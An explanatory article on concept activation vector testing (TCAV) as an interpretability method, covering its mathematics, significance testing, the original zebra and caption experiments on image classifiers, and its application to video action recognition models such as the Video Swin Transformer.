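# Concept activation testing for explaining video action recognition models

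## What a video action recognition model computes and what a concept test asks

Concept activation testing checks whether a property that people can name, such as stripes on an animal or a tennis racket in motion, influences a trained neural network's predictions. The tester collects images or clips of the property, finds a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates them from other examples, and measures how the network's output changes along that direction. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers and later applied it to video action recognition models, which take a short video and return the name of an action, such as "playing tennis" or "opening something".

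Many actions have a typical place and typical equipment, so a network can often recognize the action from a single video frame. In those cases, high accuracy is poor evidence that the network has detected any movement.

### From frames to class scores

The input to an action recognition model is a clip, a short sequence of frames, often sixteen. Sixteen frames at 224 by 224 pixels contain about 2.4 million colour values. The network passes these values through a series of layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers. The numbers that a chosen layer produces for one clip are its activations. They form a vector, a list of numbers such as (2, 1) that also marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. The last layer turns activations into logits, one raw score per action class, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The model labels the clip with the class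 that has the largest logit.

Reported accuracies are usually based on more than one clip per video. For example, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's video encoder V-JEPA 2 on one benchmark by averaging the logits over 24 views of each video (three crops of the picture at each of eight moments). A concept test uses the activations of a single clip, so it explains one term of such an average.

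Two families of network dominate, and they combine frames differently. A 3D convolutional network slides small filters over the clip in height, width and time. Each filter is a grid of weights, and at each position the network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the results. Suppose a filter has weight −1 on a pixel in one frame and +1 on the same pixel in the next. It returns 0 if the pixel's brightness stays at 5, and 4 if the brightness rises from 5 to 9, so it detects change. A filter with equal weights on both frames returns the same number whichever frame comes first, so it can't detect their order. Training determines which kind of filter the network has. One filter covers only a few frames, but each layer works on the output of the layer below, so later activations draw on longer stretches of the clip. In *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*,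 Ji, Wang and Kato ran concept tests on three standard 3D convolutional networks (C3D, R3D-18 and I3D), all with sixteen-frame clips.

A video transformer cuts the clip into small blocks instead. In the model of Patrick, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping Your Eye on the Ball*, a block spans two frames and 16 by 16 pixels, so a sixteen-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels yields 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 blocks. The network turns each block into a vector, or token, and mixes the tokens through an operation that goes by the name of attention. From every token it computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. In joint space-time attention the new vector at position $i$ is

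$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

This is a weighted average of values from the whole clip, in which the tokens whose keys best match the query get the most weight. With 1,568 tokens, comparing every token with every other takes about 2.5 million comparisons. Divided space-time attention takes about 320,000, because it compares each token first with the 196 tokens in its own time step and then with the eight tokens at its own position in the frame. Alternating the two steps still lets information travel from any block to any other.

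In both families, activations deep in the network can depend on the entire clip, so they can encode temporal concepts, such as speed or direction, which need more than one frame to define. The architecture doesn't require this, however, and the activations may encode only static concepts, which can be recognised from a single frame.

### Three datasets, and how much motion each requires

What a model learns to compute depends largely on its training data. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) introduced Kinetics-400, which has 306,245 YouTube clips of about ten seconds each in 400 classes, with no two clips from the same video. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) describes an older dataset of user-uploaded video, with 13,320 clips in 101 classes, taken from only about 2,500 videos. *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating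 visual common sense* (Goyal and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2017) introduced Something-Something, for which crowdworkers filmed videos matching caption templates such as "Picking [something] up". Its second version has 220,847 videos in 174 classes.

Something-Something depends more on motion because of its templates. The object can be a shoe or anything else within reach, so neither the object nor the room reveals much about the action. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (2020) gives the example of "Pushing something from left to right" and "Pushing something from right to left", and *STM* (2019) notes that a clip of opening something becomes a clip of closing it when played backwards. The two clips in such a pair can contain the same frames in a different order.

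Patrick and colleagues found that restricting a model to a single frame lowered its accuracy by 39% on Something-Something v2 and 7% on Kinetics-400. Comparisons between encoders also show a larger gap on Something-Something v2. Assran and colleagues ran three encoders trained on still images on the frames of each video, then trained a classifier on the combined output. The image encoders reached 84 to 89% on Kinetics-400, where the largest V-JEPA 2 model reached 87.3%, but only 50 to 55% on Something-Something v2, where it reached 77.3%. These encoders had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on video. *LeVJEPA* (2026) controls for this by training an image method and a video method on the same footage with the same amount of computation. The video-trained encoder scored 30.4% on Something-Something v2 and the image-trained one 16.9%, while on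 ImageNet, a test of still-image recognition, the image-trained encoder led by only 3.1 points.

Something-Something still doesn't test motion alone, since an image encoder gets half of the 174 classes right, which is far above chance. Kinetics also tests motion to some extent. Kay and colleagues give "headbanging" as an example of an action that one image may not be enough to identify. But their selection method probably favored clips with frames that reveal the action, because they ran image classifiers over the frames of each candidate video and cut the ten-second clip around the frames that scored highest for the action.

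### Why the right label is weak evidence

A clip of a tennis match shows a court, a net, white lines and people with rackets. A model that had learned to recognize only a green or blue rectangle with white lines would label most such clips correctly, even if no stroke were visible. Researchers edit the videos to find out how often models rely on the setting in this way.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) uses clips that show a person performing one action against the background of another, such as eating ice cream on a basketball court. Slow-Only, a convolutional action classifier, predicted the person's action in 11.71% of these clips and the action associated with the background in 26.24%. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) reports a test that erases people from the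 video and fills in the gap. TimeSformer, a transformer with divided attention, kept 69.2% of its UCF101 accuracy after the people were erased.

They also picked out thirteen UCF101 classes that people find hard to recognise without seeing several frames. With the people removed from the videos, the model still reached 79.4% accuracy on these classes, whereas a model that recognised them the way humans do should have done very badly. So the fact that humans need to see the movement doesn't show that the model uses it, at least when there are only a few classes and they also differ in their settings.

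*Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) also traces static bias to the foreground, where a model may recognize tennis from a racket in someone's hand instead of the court behind them. Relying on context is often sensible, since a court is evidence of tennis. When Zhou and colleagues cut away the background and trained Slow-Only on the segmented people alone, its accuracy on ordinary clips from 50 Kinetics classes fell from 49.93% to 23.46%. But two models with the same accuracy can rely on different evidence, and they will then fail on different videos.

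Editing a clip works only for things an editor can remove, and an editor can't remove the speed of a stroke without changing the rest of the clip. This is one reason to look inside the network.

Heatmaps are the most common way to explain a model's prediction. A heatmap colours the regions of one input that mattered most to the prediction, usually by combining a layer's activations with a measure of how strongly the class logit depends on them. *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows two heatmaps for tennis clips, one that followed the racket and another that settled on the court. A heatmap over the racket doesn't show whether its shape, colour or swing mattered, and to make a claim about the whole class, someone would have to watch many heatmaps and generalise by eye. The paper also cites earlier work in which networks with random weights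 produced much the same heatmaps as trained ones, which casts doubt on heatmaps as explanations of what a network learned.

### Gradient, linear classifier and cosine similarity

A concept test uses a direction in activation space instead of the location. Three pieces of elementary mathematics are enough to understand it, and a toy layer with two activations can illustrate them. Suppose a clip produces the activations $a = (2, 1)$.

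A gradient lists the rate at which an output changes for a very small change in each input number. Suppose the gradient of the "playing tennis" logit at this clip is (3, −1). Raising the first activation by 0.01 then raises the logit by about 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01. These rates hold only near the point where they were computed, so the gradient may be different at another clip.

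A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1, the clip at (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, so it counts as an example of the concept, say "racket in motion". A clip at (0.5, 0.5) scores only 0.7, so it doesn't count as one. The points that score exactly 1 form a straight line. The weight vector (0.6, 0.8), called the concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to this line and points to the side where the concept examples lie.

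Putting the gradient and the CAV together gives the quantity at the centre of the test. Conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the class logit changes when the activations move along the CAV, and one obtains it by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding:

$$(3, -1) \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = 1.8 - 0.8 = 1.0$$

The directional derivative is positive here, so moving the model's activations slightly towards "racket in motion" raises the tennis logit for this clip. The full test repeats the calculation over many clips of a class and reports the fraction of clips with a positive result.

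Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree, regardless of the vectors' lengths. It is the same sum of products divided by both lengths, and it runs from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1, it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If the second vector were the CAV for "tennis court", the toy layer would barely distinguish a moving racket from a court. Real layers have far more dimensions in which to separate concepts. The transformer of Patrick and colleagues uses 768 numbers per token, and two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

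### Readable, used, and the only thing measured

When people say that a network "has" a concept, they may be making any of three claims, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

A concept is readable from the activations if a classifier trained on some clips can recognise the concept in the activations of clips not used in training. This shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but leaves open whether any later layer uses that information.

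A classifier can recognise a concept even when the model's prediction does not depend on it. If the classifier in the toy layer stays the same but the gradient changes to (4, −3), sensitivity along the CAV becomes 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The classifier still recognises moving rackets as well as before, but a small step along its direction does not change the logit. Something similar happens in practice. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) examines a system that joins a V-JEPA video encoder to a language model, and tests it with questions about relative speed. A linear classifier recovers the right answer 87% of the time from the encoder's activations and 84% of the time from the component that passes them to the language model, but the full system answers at chance.

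*ORDO* (2026) locates a similar loss more precisely. In Qwen3-VL-8B, another video-language model, linear classifiers recover temporal information with 80% accuracy from video tokens in the middle layers, but with at most 62% accuracy from the last token, where the answer forms. Further training on examples in which frame order matters raised accuracy from the last token to 80% or more but changed the video tokens little, so the model was already computing the information before this training. Neither system is an action classifier with a fixed list of classes, but for those classifiers too, the ability to read information from a model's activations should not count as evidence that the model uses it.

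The measured direction may not represent that concept alone. If every example of "racket in motion" comes from a tennis match and the other clips show kitchens and streets, the classifier can separate the two sets by the court. The resulting CAV will be labeled "racket in motion" but will also represent the court to a large degree. Conceptual sensitivity may then be strongly positive, and the prediction may depend on that direction, even if the model does not rely on the moving racket. Researchers call a CAV entangled when it also responds to a concept other than the one on its label.

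Temporal concepts are especially prone to this problem because movement also changes how the frames look. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, point out that a classifier which recovers speed may be using a set of positions, such as "object here" and "object slightly further left", even if the network doesn't encode speed anywhere. Simple controls catch some of these cases. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) trains classifiers on the activations of video models, then shuffles the frames of each clip or repeats one frame throughout. Repeating a frame hurt performance for every model. Shuffling did not change the linear classifier's result on V-JEPA 2.1, to two decimal places. That classifier evidently needs several different frames but doesn't use their order, so naming its direction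 after a movement with a beginning and an end would overstate what it detects.

### Supplied, discovered and built-in concepts

The source of the concept partly determines which of the three questions is hardest. In the original form of the test, a user supplies the concept by naming it and collecting examples, as Saha and colleagues did with rackets, balls and players. Users can test exactly the hypothesis they care about, but they can only test hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and any accidental pattern in the examples becomes part of the CAV.

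An algorithm can instead discover concepts. Ji and colleagues cut videos into segments that extend over space and time, then group segments with similar activations and use each group as the example set for one concept. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, finds directions without example sets. Discovery can find cues that nobody would have listed. A person then looks at each group of segments and names it, for example "hand" or "grass", but the name can miss what the segments actually have in common.

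Designers can also build concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts and then computes the class from those scores alone, so anyone can see how much each score contributes to a class. As with a CAV, though, the score labelled "swinging a racket" may respond to the surrounding court rather than the swing.

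## Stripes and zebras: the original test on image classifiers

Concept activation testing began with photographs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to measure how much an image classifier's "zebra" prediction depends on stripes. They named their method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It doesn't require retraining the network, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the labels the network learned. *TCAV* (Kim, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), an earlier draft of the same work, gives the example of a network with a "doctor" class. A method that scores pixels can't measure whether the doctor prediction depends on gender, because no pixel stands for "woman", but a tester using TCAV can try to measure this by collecting pictures of women.

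### From photographs to a score

The tester chooses a class, a concept and a layer of the network, and then works through six steps.

1. Collect a set of images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images, often of the same size. The 2017 draft used between 30 and 500 pictures per concept.
2. Run all the images through the network and record the activations at the chosen layer. A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions with many numbers at each, and the tester flattens the grid into one long list. A grid of 14 by 14 positions with 500 numbers at each gives 98,000 activations.
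3. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept images from those of the random images.
4. Take the classifier's weight vector and divide it by its own length. The result, a unit normal to the boundary between the two sets, is the CAV.
5. For each image of the class, here each zebra photograph, compute the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations and multiply it by the CAV. The result is the image's conceptual sensitivity to stripes.
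6. Count the zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity and divide by the number of zebra photographs.

To write steps 5 and 6 as formulas, split the network in two at layer $\ell$. The first part, $f_\ell$, turns an image $x$ into activations. The second part, $h_{\ell,k}$, turns those activations into the logit for class $k$. With $v_C^\ell$ for the CAV of concept $C$, the conceptual sensitivity is

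$$S_{C,k,\ell}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{\ell,k}\big(f_\ell(x) + \varepsilon\, v_C^\ell\big) - h_{\ell,k}\big(f_\ell(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_{\ell,k}\big(f_\ell(x)\big) \cdot v_C^\ell$$

The fraction in the middle is the change in the logit per unit of movement along the CAV, and the limit shrinks that movement towards nothing. If $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$, the TCAV score is

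$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,\ell} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,\ell}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a toy layer has two activations, the CAV for stripes is (0.8, 0.6), and the tester has five zebra photographs.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Conceptual sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4 | yes |
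| 3 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.24 + 0.06 = −0.18 | no |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | no |
| 5 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.48 + 0.18 = 0.66 | yes |

Three of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, in which a score near 1 means the concept pushes predictions towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes them away from the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

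The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. If photograph 5 had a sensitivity of 66 instead of 0.66, the score would still be 0.6. A concept with sensitivities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, −5 and −5 would also score 0.6, although its average sensitivity is about −2, compared with +0.24 in the table. A score of 0.5 can come from a concept that hardly affects any photograph, or from one that strongly helps half of them and strongly hurts the rest.

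Small sensitivities cause the opposite problem, because a slight change in the CAV can flip their signs. Turning the CAV by 11 degrees, to about (0.9, 0.44), moves photograph 4's sensitivity from −0.2 to just above zero, which raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8. *α-TCAV* (2026) proposes replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth function of the sensitivity, so that a value just above zero counts for less than a large one.

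### Five hundred runs against chance

The CAV depends on which random images the tester draws, so a single score could be due to chance, even if it is extreme. A linear classifier will produce a weight vector even for two sets of random images. If the gradients of most zebra photographs point roughly the same way, the directional derivative along this meaningless vector will have the same sign for most of them, and the score will be close to 0 or 1.

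These meaningless scores average 0.5 over many draws when both random sets are equally large. Swapping the sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, and both assignments are equally likely. Kim and colleagues therefore use 0.5 as the baseline. They train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with the same concept images and a new set of random ones, and compute a TCAV score for each run. They then compare the average score with 0.5 using a t-test, which is two-sided because a score reliably below 0.5 is also a finding.

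The t-test divides the distance between the average and 0.5 by the standard error, which is the spread of the scores over the square root of the number of runs:

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. If a concept fails the test, they drop its CAV from the results.

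Kim's conference slides, *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, describe a slightly different comparison. The t-test compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained only on random images, instead of with the fixed value 0.5. The expected average of the random scores is also 0.5, but this comparison accounts for their spread as well.

The significance test filtered out at least one misleading result. At one middle layer of an image network, CAVs for the concept "dotted" gave a high score for the zebra class, but they failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

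A concept can pass the test without being important, though. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 500 runs, the standard error is 0.0045 and $t$ is about 4.5, which is highly significant. With 30 runs, the standard error is 0.018 and $t$ is about 1.1, which is not significant. *E-TCAV* (2026), for example, trains 30 CAVs per concept and uses a two-sided threshold of 0.05. Because the same slight tendency can pass or fail depending on the number of runs, it makes sense to report the average score along with the test result.

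The test also can't detect an accidental pattern in the concept images, such as grass behind every striped animal. Every run uses the same concept images, so the 500 scores may still agree very well.

### Dots, stripes and meshes

Random photographs differ from striped ones in many ways besides stripes. For instance, a texture fills the frame in close-ups of striped cloth but not in street scenes. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) calls the choice of negative examples "rather arbitrary" and notes that the sensitivities and the score may depend strongly on it.

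A relative CAV uses images of other named concepts as the negative examples. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with dotted, striped and meshed textures. To get the relative CAV for stripes, the tester trains the classifier to separate striped images from a combined set of dotted and meshed images.

Suppose that random photographs in the toy layer have average activations of (0, 0), striped ones (3, 4), dotted ones (3, 0) and meshed ones (3, 2), and that the classifier's direction runs from the average of the negative examples to the average of the positive ones. With random photographs as the negative examples, the stripe direction is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) at unit length. With dotted and meshed images instead, which together average (3, 1), the relative direction is (0, 3), or (0, 1) at unit length. The first activation drops out because it is equally high for all three textures.

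The two CAVs can give sensitivities of opposite sign for the same photograph. With a gradient of (1, −0.5), the sensitivity to stripes is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 against random images and −0.5 against the other textures. Moving the photograph's activations from random images towards stripes raises the zebra logit, but moving them from dots and meshes towards stripes lowers it. A low relative score therefore means that the alternatives would raise the class's logit more than the concept would, though the concept may still raise it.

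With just two concepts, the relative CAV for stripes over dots points in the opposite direction from the one for dots over stripes. If no sensitivity is exactly zero, the two TCAV scores add up to 1, so reporting the second adds no information.

### What the scores found in two public networks

Kim and colleagues computed relative scores for every layer of GoogleNet and for the last three layers of Inception V3, two networks that sort photographs into everyday categories. Some results were expected, such as the relevance of stripes to zebras. Others suggested associations in the training photographs. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and photographs of people of one race were relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network was given race or gender labels.

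Earlier researchers had generated pictures that strongly activate a network's dumbbell unit, and the pictures showed an arm attached to the dumbbell. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each of several concepts from an image search engine and found that "arms" scored higher for the "dumbbell" class than the other concepts did. Thirty pictures is very few for a layer with tens of thousands of activations, so the earlier finding, made with a different method, is important supporting evidence.

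The scores also varied by layer, so a TCAV score is incomplete unless the layer is reported with it. Stripes influenced the zebra prediction in earlier layers, while the race concept had more influence close to the output.

In a small experiment in the appendix, Kim and colleagues made targeted changes to pixels so that the network labeled a picture of noise as a zebra with 100% confidence, and a photograph of something other than a zebra as one with 99%. In both cases the distribution of TCAV scores differed from that of ordinary zebra photographs. Although the label was the same, the activations that led to it were different, and so were the gradients at those activations.

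### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Nobody knows in advance how much GoogleNet relies on stripes, so plausible zebra scores can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test case where they could estimate the right answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each, such as the word "cab" at the bottom of a picture of a cab. A network trained on these images could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or both.

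Kim and colleagues varied how reliable the captions were by replacing correct ones with random words, such as "rabbit". At 0% noise every caption matched its picture, at 30% each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced, and at 100% all of them were replaced. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level, and then tested them on pictures without captions. A network should still do well on these if it had learned to recognise the object, and badly if it had learned to read the caption.

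The concept test used two kinds of CAV. The image CAVs came from pictures of each class. For the caption CAVs, the researchers kept the captions and randomly shuffled all other pixels, so only the words remained legible.

The scores followed the accuracies closely. For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied more on the caption and sometimes more on the picture, and both measures rose as the noise increased.

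Kim and colleagues call this an approximate ground truth. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can find the right class from the picture alone, but not that it ignores a caption when there is one, since it may have learned to use both. The cucumber result is therefore more convincing, because the score was in the right direction and also changed with accuracy from one network to the next.

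They then checked whether people could get the same information from saliency maps, which are heatmaps that score individual pixels. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at maps from the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, the worker viewed four images with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence out of five.

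Workers using the maps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or chose the wrong one. For cabs at 0% noise, they judged the caption more important, although the network had relied more on the picture. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The two kinds of map never both conveyed the right answer in the same case.

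The study makes a good case against using these maps to decide between two overlapping concepts. But its comparison with TCAV is lopsided, because the workers had to interpret the maps, while the researchers interpreted the TCAV scores themselves.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Kim, later filled this gap in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and required more than 85% of them to switch to the class trained with the signal. This is stronger evidence than the caption experiment provided, because it directly measures the signal's effect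 on the prediction.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, and it gave no false positives on networks that didn't rely on them. It detected the blur poorly, even when they tested for it explicitly. When they left the planted signal out of the list of concepts, the scores for the remaining concepts didn't differ significantly between faulty and sound networks, so a tester who doesn't think of hospital tags won't discover them from scores for medical concepts.

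They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Among participants warned about possible spurious signals, the median rating for a faulty model was 2 with TCAV scores, 3 with saliency maps and 4 with no explanation. Without the warning, the median with TCAV was 3, and no explanation method led people to reject the faulty model conclusively. So the scores helped people who had been warned, which the caption study had left open.

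### Where the scores disagreed with an eye doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't treated. Doctors look for particular signs in photographs of the back of the eye and grade the disease from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most advanced). Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that predicts the grade, using those signs as the concepts, and discussed the results with a specialist. Kim reports that the network was 85% accurate.

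At level 4, the scores agreed with medical practice. Concepts that doctors associate with this level, such as scars from laser treatment, had high scores, and a sign that isn't diagnostic of it had a low score. The network was also accurate at this level.

At level 1, the scores differed from how doctors grade the disease. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, are a sign of level 1 and correctly scored high. But a related concept, abbreviated in the paper as HMA, also scored fairly high, although doctors treat it as a sign of a higher level and it is more common in level 2 eyes. The network made a matching mistake, often grading level 1 eyes as level 2. The specialist said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

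The score alone doesn't establish that HMA caused the mistake. A positive sensitivity for level 1 means that a small step towards HMA raises the level 1 logit, which on its own would favour the correct grade. The step pushes the prediction towards level 2 only if it raises the level 2 logit more, for example by 0.5 when the level 1 logit rises by 0.2. To explain a confusion between two classes, the tester has to compare the sensitivities of both logits. The tester could also reduce the network's reliance on HMA, as the specialist suggested, and see whether it then mistakes fewer level 1 eyes for level 2.

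### Why an accurate concept classifier is not enough

Kim and colleagues measured how accurately each CAV's concept classifier sorted held-out images, a third as many as they had used for training, and compared the results across layers. Accuracy was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, and rose in later layers for more abstract ones such as objects and people. They treat this accuracy as a rough lower bound on how well the network has learned a concept by each layer, since a linear classifier can miss information encoded in a more complicated form.

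The classifier must be tested on held-out pictures because, with 98,000 activations and a few hundred images, a linear classifier can nearly always separate any two sets of training images perfectly, including two random ones. If its accuracy falls to chance on the held-out pictures, the CAV doesn't represent the concept and its TCAV score has no useful meaning.

High accuracy on new images shows that the concept can be read from that layer's activations, but the network may not use it. The classifier's only input is the output of $f_\ell$, so its accuracy would be the same whatever $h_{\ell,k}$ computed from the activations.

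*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes CAV methods as an attempt to close the gap between what a classifier can detect and what the model uses. Because the score relies on the model's gradient, a concept that the model doesn't use should get a low score. The paper adds that in practice the scores can be unstable and reflect the influence of correlated concepts. The score also counts only the sign of each effect and ignores its size, so a concept that the model barely uses can get the highest possible score if its effect is always positive.

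### A very small step

The gradient describes the logit only near the image's own activations, so the logit may behave quite differently further along the CAV. Suppose that moving a distance $t$ along the stripe direction changes the zebra logit by $2t - t^2$. The sensitivity is positive because the logit initially rises at a rate of 2 per unit. However, the logit peaks at 1 above its starting value when $t = 1$, returns to its starting value at $t = 2$, and is 3 below it at $t = 3$.

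Sensitivity can also be zero for a concept with a large effect. Many networks contain units that output nothing until their input passes a threshold. If a step of size $t$ changes the logit by the larger of 0 and $t - 1$, a small step does nothing and a step of 3 adds 2. Similarly, in a very clear photograph of a zebra, removing the stripes may change the logit even though slightly strengthening or weakening them does not.

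In the 2017 draft, Kim and colleagues took larger steps. They added the whole CAV to an image's activations, or subtracted it, ran the rest of the network on the result, and counted the images for which the class probability rose or fell. They admitted that this was "a bit ad-hoc", because the vector's length, and so the step size, could depend on how they had trained the classifier. Long steps can also produce activations that no real photograph would, and the network's output for those activations means little.

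A derivative along a unit vector avoids both problems, but it can only be used to answer a narrower question. Even a score of 1 for stripes doesn't show whether the network would still recognise a zebra without them. To find out, a tester would have to paint the stripes out of the photographs, the kind of retouching that the draft describes as tedious and that CAVs were supposed to make unnecessary.

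## Playing tennis: the test applied to a video transformer

Kim and colleagues ended their paper on image classifiers by suggesting trying other kinds of data next, including video. Saha and colleagues did so in 2024 with Video-TCAV, described in a six-page workshop paper. They tested one class, "playing tennis" from Kinetics-400, in one network, the Video Swin Transformer. This network computes attention within small blocks of space and time and shifts the blocks between layers, so information gradually spreads across the clip.

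Clips of moving rackets and players scored higher for the tennis class than frozen pictures of the same things, especially near the network's output. This would be good evidence that the network recognises tennis partly by its motion if the clips and pictures differed only in motion and the scores measured how much each matters, but there are problems with both assumptions.

### Two heatmaps of tennis clips

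Saha and colleagues began with Grad-CAM, a popular way of making heatmaps. It uses the activations of a late layer, which has several channels, each with one number per position in the clip. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the class logit over all positions, and then adds up the weighted activations at each position. With $A_k(t,i,j)$ for channel $k$ at time $t$ and position $(i,j)$, $y$ for the logit and $N$ for the number of positions, a version for video is

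$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(t,i,j)}, \qquad H(t,i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(t,i,j)\Big)$$

Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A position with activations (2, 1) gets 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and appears in a warm color on the map. A position with activations (1, 4) gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which the formula replaces with zero.

Saha and colleagues gave the network a sequence of frames and computed the Grad-CAM gradients for the whole sequence, because running Grad-CAM on each frame as a separate image would discard whatever the network computes from several frames together. This produced the two heatmaps mentioned earlier. The first highlighted the moving rackets, and the second highlighted the court but not the players, although they were in the frame.

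Two clips can't show how often the network relies on the court. *Human-Centric Transformer for Domain Adaptive Action Recognition* (2024) uses a "Human Ratio", which measures how much the warm part of a Grad-CAM map overlaps with boxes that annotators drew around the people performing the action. Computing such a ratio over many tennis videos would show whether the court heatmap was typical, but it wouldn't separate movement from appearance. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit of heatmaps with football, where heat over a player and a ball could reflect the kick, the path of the ball or the static surroundings.

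### Cutting concept clips out of tennis videos

Clips that show only a moving racket are much harder to find than pictures of stripes, which a tester can get from an image search. Saha and colleagues made their own clips with YOLO-v7, an object detector that draws boxes around 80 kinds of object. They ran it on tennis videos from the part of the Kinetics-400 test set that they used to make concepts, and kept the boxes around people, tennis rackets and sports balls. Because the detector makes mistakes, they checked all the concept clips by hand.

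For the static concepts, they cut out one box and repeated the image to make a three-minute video, since the network accepts only video. The length adds no information because every frame is the same.

For the moving concepts, the researchers followed one object from frame to frame. A match has at least two players and two rackets, so they had to make sure that a clip didn't jump from one player or racket to another. The box around the object also changes size as the racket turns or the player moves, so they made each clip as large as its largest box, centred the smaller crops and padded the space around them. If the largest box measures 120 by 80 pixels and a later one 60 by 40, the later crop fills only a quarter of its frame.

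They made 25 to 30 clips per concept and collected 30 tennis videos for computing the scores. Each random set had 30 clips drawn from their whole collection, which also included activities such as dining and dancing.

These are small samples. With 30 tennis videos, a score can change only in steps of about 0.03. If the true share of tennis videos with a positive sensitivity were 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.09, so a score of 0.4 or 0.6 would not be unusual.

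### Scores at three depths

Saha and colleagues used relative CAVs at three layers. For each concept, they used all the other concepts in its group as negative examples (one-vs-rest).

| Clips | Earlier layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen concepts and a random concept | Named concepts are hard to tell from the random one | The random concept still matters |
| Moving concepts and a random concept | Named concepts are easier to tell from the random one, but results are broadly similar to the frozen case | Named concepts matter far more, and the random one hardly at all |
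| Frozen and moving versions of one concept | The moving version scores higher in most layers | The moving version dominates completely |

Saha and colleagues interpret the frozen scores as a sign that a racket or a player gives the network some context but doesn't identify the action. They also compare the rise in the moving concepts' scores with human vision, in which one brain area processes basic visual features and a later one handles motion. Three layers of one network are weak evidence for that comparison. The rise may have a simpler explanation, because the CAVs at each layer come from separate classifiers. If a concept is easier to read in deeper layers, the CAV there will match it better. Saha and colleagues don't report the classifiers' held-out accuracies, which would help to check this.

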